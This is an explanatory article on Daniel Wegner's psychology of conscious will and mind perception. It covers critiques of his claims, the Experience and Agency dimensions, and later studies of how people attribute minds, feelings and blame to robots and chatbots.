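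Wegner concluded from such cases that one system in the mind produces actions and another produces the experience of will. In *When consciousness matters* (2002), Nahmias accepts most of the cases but makes several objections to what he sees as Wegner's next step, which is to treat conscious intention as a by-product with no influence on the act it seems to cause.

The most important objection is that exceptions do not establish a rule. A hologram can make someone see an orange that is not there, Nahmias writes, but this does not show that oranges are not the usual cause of seeing oranges. Likewise, people may sometimes have the feeling without the act, or the act without the feeling, while conscious intentions still cause acts in ordinary cases. Showing that two separate brain systems are involved does not help Wegner's case either, since separate systems can affect each other. He would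 have needed evidence that the processes behind conscious intentions have no influence on the processes that produce behavior, which cases of hypnosis, table-turning and alien hands do not provide.

For ordinary movements, Wegner cited an experiment by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, who had asked people to move a finger whenever they felt like it and to note the time on a clock when they first became aware of intending to. Brain activity began at least 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people placed their first awareness of the intention 350 to 400 milliseconds after that activity began. Wegner took this to suggest that the brain had started the action before the conscious intention appeared. Nahmias replies that the participants had already consciously decided to follow the instructions and move a finger at some point. Libet's timings do not show that this earlier decision had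 no effect. Libet himself thought that people still had time to veto the movement.

The same objection applies outside the laboratory. Someone who decides to drive home does not consciously will each turn of the wheel. A trained athlete may score without any thought just beforehand, but still feels responsible for the goal. In such cases, Nahmias argues, conscious thought shapes the action earlier, through planning and practice. These examples also pose a problem for the priority condition, because people seem to feel that the acts are theirs without a matching thought in the few seconds before.

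In 2004 Wegner replied to researchers who had published comments on the book, several of whom had also objected that he was drawing a rule from exceptions. He said he did not find this convincing. He wrote that if the Earth briefly circled a Wal-Mart in Duluth one day, the theory that it orbits the Sun would have to be abandoned. Likewise, he argued, if the feeling of will came directly from causing the act, it should always be right. He even said that since the feeling can be mistaken, we must conclude that it is never correct. He thought it simpler to suppose that one system always produces the feeling than that people have a second, infallible one for ordinary actions.

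This argument works against anyone who thinks the feeling of will is infallible, but not against someone who thinks it is usually accurate. A fuel gauge that sometimes sticks is not a direct view into the tank, but it can still be right on most days, and its faults don't show whether fuel makes the car go. Wegner came close to accepting this in the same reply, where he said that the system producing the feeling gets it right much of the time. So "never correct" can only sensibly mean that the feeling is never direct knowledge.

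He also denied that he had ruled out an influence of thought on action. He complained that people who heard his lectures often came away thinking he had said that planning does not affect what we do. His theory was about the experience of will, and he said it did not depend on Libet's results. He answered the objection about plans by saying that the feeling of having willed something is a reconstruction, whether it comes long before the act or just before it. That may be true of the feeling, but it gives no reason to doubt that the plan helped cause the act. By this point, Wegner was not claiming otherwise.

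After he said this, the remaining disagreement was partly about the word "illusion." Wegner recalled that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had warned him before publication that it was a fighting word. Nahmias thinks "incomplete" would be more accurate. Nobody sees the molecules at work when one billiard ball strikes another, but we don't usually call the collision an illusion. Likewise, people can be right that their intention moved their arm even if they don't know what happened in their brain. Nahmias also doubts that people feel infallible about why they act, since they have learned otherwise from friends, novels and Freud.

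Wegner thought the experience of will was useful. He compared it to a ship's compass, which helps the pilot know where the ship is going but does not steer it. The feeling helps people remember which acts were theirs and lets them feel guilt and pride. Nahmias finds this unsatisfying because people want their conscious decisions to affect what they do, and the feeling that their decisions have an effect is a poor substitute. His objection is fair against the stronger claim that all the real causes of action are unconscious. It is much weaker against the claim Wegner defended in 2004, which allows that conscious decisions can affect actions and denies only that people can tell from the feeling alone when this has happened.

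## How did he think people decide what has a mind?

Wegner thought that people rely on inference even to decide whether they willed their own actions. They can only infer what is in other minds, because nobody can observe another's thoughts or feelings. The abstract of a 2009 National Science Foundation grant to Harvard, listed in Grantome, gives the example of a patient in a persistent vegetative state, whose body functions but who does not seem to communicate or move on purpose, so nobody can see directly whether "someone is home." The same difficulty arises with infants, animals and computers. Wegner studied how people make these judgments and how the judgments affect the way they treat others, rather than which of these patients, infants, animals or computers have minds.

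### The 2007 survey

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) used an online survey about 13 characters to test whether people rank minds on a single scale, from no mind at all to a full human mind. Seven of the characters were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a woman who had recently died, God, and Kismet, a robot that responded to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling.

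Eighteen versions of the survey each dealt with one mental capacity, such as hunger, pain, planning or telling right from wrong. Respondents saw the characters two at a time, in all 78 possible pairs, and marked on a five-point scale which had more of that capacity. For example, they might judge whether the baby or Kismet was more capable of joy. Six other versions asked for personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. The team analyzed 2,399 completed surveys, probably from fewer people, since anyone could take more than one.

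The researchers averaged the answers to give each character a score on each capacity. They then checked which capacities were correlated, for example whether the characters that scored high on hunger also scored high on fear. They used factor analysis to find a small number of underlying dimensions that could account for all the correlations, and two were enough. Wegner and his colleagues named them Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, and Agency, the perceived capacity to act and plan. Hunger, fear and pain correlated most closely with Experience, while self-control, morality and memory correlated most closely with Agency. Some capacities, including consciousness and joy, correlated almost equally with both.

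Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the scores and Agency for 8%. These figures appear to come from before rotation, a routine step that lines up each dimension with a distinct set of capacities. The published results after rotation imply that each dimension accounted for about 48%. The 88% therefore mostly reflects a general difference between characters with more mind and characters with less, so the single scale was incomplete rather than simply wrong. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016), in *Varieties of experience*, also object that 13 characters are too few for an analysis of 18 capacities, and that such a small table was unlikely to reveal much more than one dimension.

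The second dimension still helps explain the results. Respondents rated normal adults high on both Experience and Agency, and the dead woman low on both. They rated the baby high on Experience but low on Agency, and saw God as able to act but hardly able to feel. They rated Kismet's Agency between the chimpanzee's and the five-year-old girl's, but its Experience about the same as the dead woman's.

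The fetus and the man in a vegetative state scored low on Agency and in the middle on Experience. Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* attributes the middling Experience scores to disagreement about whether the two can feel. That may be right, but the average could also fall in the middle if people agreed that both feel a little.

Most respondents were Christian, and some ratings varied with religion and politics. Respondents who were more religious gave God more Agency, and Republicans gave Kismet less Agency than Democrats did. But the team found 23 significant differences in 234 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 12, so no single difference deserves much weight.

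### Moral agents and moral patients

Philosophers call someone who can do right or wrong a moral agent, and someone who can be treated rightly or wrongly a moral patient. Two of the personal judgments connected these roles with the two dimensions. One survey asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. The answers correlated much more strongly with Agency (r = 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with Experience (0.22). Another survey asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and Experience was the stronger correlate (0.85, compared with 0.26 for Agency).

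This explains why people protect a baby but do not blame it. Kurt Gray applied the same idea to patients in a vegetative state. If people think a patient can feel, withdrawing life support seems wrong to them. But the correlations rest on only 13 characters, and they do not show which judgment comes first. People might spare a creature because they think it can feel, or decide it can feel because hurting it seems wrong.

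Ward, Andrew Olsen and Wegner tested the second possibility in *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013). According to PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* (2013), some participants read about a nurse who deliberately unplugged the food supply of a patient in a vegetative state, while others read that she did her job properly. Those who read about the harm saw more mind in the patient. The researchers found the same with a corpse, and with a "highly complex social robot" called George that a scientist stabbed with a scalpel. Participants saw more capacity for hunger, self-control and planning in the victims, as well as for pain.

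A fifth experiment had the opposite result. Participants who read that a boss had abused Sharon, a fully conscious woman, thought she had less mind and was less able to feel pain than did those who read that he had behaved normally. This result agrees with earlier research on dehumanization. Ward and his colleagues concluded that harm leads people to see more mind in a victim whose mind they doubt, but less in one whose mind they already accept.

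Ward explained the first four results by saying that when people sense a wrong, they assume someone must be there to suffer it. A simpler explanation is that readers may take the attacker's behavior as a clue, since people seldom bother to be cruel to an object. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites a later finding that gives this some support, which is that people also see more mind in a robot after imagining others treating it kindly. If kindness has the same effect as cruelty, people may see more mind in a robot simply because somebody treats it as if it had one.

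### Why humanlike robots unsettle people

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until, at some point, the robots become unnerving. He called this drop in liking the uncanny valley. Some researchers attributed it to odd facial features, others to reminders of death. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed that humanlike robots are unnerving because their faces make people think they can feel, which people do not expect of a machine.

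They ran three experiments with people they recruited in subway stations and campus dining halls. In the first, 120 people watched a 12-second film that showed either the face of Kaspar, a childlike robot, or only the wiring at its back. In the second, 45 people read about a supercomputer. In the third, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read about his mental capacities. Everyone rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

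| What people saw or read about | Mean unease |
|---|---|
| Kaspar from behind | 1.32 |
| Kaspar's face | 1.77 |
| A powerful but otherwise normal computer | 1.22 |
| A computer that can plan and control itself | 1.36 |
| A computer that can feel hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |
| A normal man | 1.88 |
| A man who cannot plan or set goals | 1.98 |
| A man who cannot feel pain, pleasure or fear | 2.88 |

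The Kaspar experiment is the weakest of the three. People who saw the robot's face rated the robot higher on Experience than people who saw its wiring did (1.71 against 1.30) and about the same on Agency, and those who rated it higher on Experience felt more uneasy. But the face was only slightly unnerving, the experimenters knew which film each person was watching, and a strange face might cause both the unease and the impression of feeling.

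The supercomputer had no face, so appearance cannot explain why it disturbed people when it was described as able to feel. But the two descriptions of the computer were not quite equally strong. Describing it as having feelings raised its Experience rating by 3.5 points, while describing it as able to plan raised its Agency rating by only about 2.1. The experiment with the man avoids this problem because its two descriptions lowered the ratings by similar amounts. People still found the man without feelings clearly the more disturbing of the two.

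Gray and Wegner concluded that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and become uneasy when either expectation fails. Their results fit this conclusion, but most of the evidence comes from reactions to short written descriptions. They acknowledged that they had used few examples and that other things also contribute to the uncanny valley. Monkeys react to it too, which suggests that it does not always depend on ideas about minds. Gray and Wegner also suggested that a sophisticated chatbot that conveyed emotions might be unnerving, but they did not test one.

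### *The Mind Club* and rival accounts

Gray and Wegner's book *The Mind Club* (2016) brings these findings together for general readers. Jefferson Public Radio's *Thinking About The Thinking Of Others* describes its subject as people's attitudes toward each other, other animals and even some inanimate objects. The book treats minds as members of a club that people let others into or keep them out of. It distinguishes thinking doers, who have Agency and can be blamed, from vulnerable feelers, who have Experience and can be wronged. Machines are one of its doubtful cases because people readily accept them as doers but resist the idea that they can feel.

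The main objection to this scheme, made by Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, is that each respondent in the 2007 survey compared characters on only one capacity. Someone who judged joy did not have to consider how it relates to pain. Characters rated high for joy tended to be rated high for pain too, but this does not show that people regard joy and pain as the same kind of thing.

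Weisman and her colleagues therefore asked each person to rate one being on 40 capacities. In two of their four studies the being was either a beetle or a robot, because people disagree about what these can do. The researchers could then see whether the people who thought a beetle could feel pain were also the ones who thought it could feel fear. The four studies included more than 1,600 American adults and produced three groups of capacities, which the team called body, heart and mind.

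Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, also found three groups, but different ones. In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (2019), he named them Affect, Moral and Mental Regulation, and Reality Interaction. The table shows where some capacities belong in each account, using the first of Malle's studies.

| Capacity | 2007 survey | Weisman and colleagues | Malle |
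|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger and pain | Experience | Body | Affect |
| Pride | Experience | Heart | Moral and Mental Regulation |
| Morality | Agency | Heart | Moral and Mental Regulation |
| Memory | Agency | Mind | Reality Interaction |

Agency does worse than Experience in these comparisons. Malle's Affect is close to Experience, but the capacities that made up Agency are split between his other two groups. He had thought them a mixed collection from the start, since remembering something and telling right from wrong are not obviously ways of acting. He also notes that Wegner's own 2006 study with Megan Kozak and Abigail Marsh found three dimensions: emotion, intention and cognition. Even three may not always be enough, since Malle found five when he asked people which capacities they would like a robot to have.

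The number evidently depends on which capacities and beings researchers ask about, but studies keep finding that people separate bodily sensations from thought and self-control. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, a 2025 paper on how Americans think about the minds of infants and children, found this division again, along with two groups of feelings that had no clear precedent in the earlier work.

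The objection limits the 2007 finding but does not refute it. When Weisman and her colleagues repeated the original survey with 248 people, they found the same two dimensions, Experience and Agency. They suggest that people may use these dimensions to compare different beings, and use body, heart and mind to think about what goes on inside a single being. If they are right, the two dimensions are still useful for asking how a robot differs from a baby, but should not be taken as the basic parts into which people divide the mind. Gray does not seem to have published a direct reply.

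### Judging robots and chatbots

Researchers have since applied the two dimensions to machines that did not exist in 2007. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities from 0 to 100. The AI systems scored between 22 and 39 for Agency, compared with 4 for a rock and 94 for an adult human. For Experience they scored between 5 and 17, with Jennie, a robot puppy, scoring highest. ChatGPT's Experience score did not differ significantly from a rock's.

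Those Agency scores are surprisingly low. In 2007 people rated Kismet above a chimpanzee, but in the newer survey they rated every AI system far below one, although several could do much more than Kismet. This is probably partly because the 2007 measure of Agency included memory and communication, which people readily attribute to machines, while Ladak and colleagues asked only about planning and self-control.

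Their results also complicate the link between Agency and blame. For the humans, animals and objects in the survey, ratings of moral agency, which covered responsibility for harm, rose with Agency and were almost unrelated to Experience. For the AI systems, these ratings rose about equally with both. People also rated some machines as more responsible than their perceived minds would suggest. Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored about as high as a chimpanzee for moral agency, perhaps because it can kill people.

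Blame of this kind could matter in court. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a fake kidnapping. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system. When the researchers explained that the system could not legally be at fault, jurors often moved that share to the victim or the person using the AI, rather than to the company that deployed it.

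The participants in Ladak's survey saw only a picture and a short description of each system. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) had people talk for 15 minutes with a companion made with the chatbot app Replika. On a scale from 1 to 7, the participants rated AI in general at 4.24 for Agency and 2.31 for Experience before the conversation, and rated the companion at 3.92 and 2.29 afterward. The ratings do not show that anyone's opinion changed, because they were about different things, but the conversation evidently did not persuade most people that the chatbot could feel.

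The more people initially believed AI could feel, the more suitable they thought the chatbot was for the close, coordinated side of companionship. This is in some tension with the idea that a machine that seems to feel is unnerving, although Banks and Li did not measure unease, and people can be drawn to something that also disturbs them. Children show a similar gap between the two dimensions. In the 2026 study *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, they attributed about as much Agency to a chatbot as to a human character, Ms. Shelby, but less Experience.

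Other surveys seem to show much more belief in machine feelings. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a study in which most of the Americans questioned saw some possibility that large language models are conscious. Ladak and colleagues describe another survey, in which 10% of Americans believed that ChatGPT was sentient. These findings are compatible with a low average rating, because people can consider something possible but unlikely, and a small minority of believers may barely raise the average.

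None of these figures is evidence about whether a chatbot feels anything. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* (2026) warns against confusing how people experience a system with whether it is sentient. In Wegner's own experiments, for example, reading about harm led people to see more mind in George, the robot, and less in Sharon, although the harm did not change how much mind either had. People's ratings can be too high or too low, so ChatGPT's low score for Experience does not show that it feels nothing.
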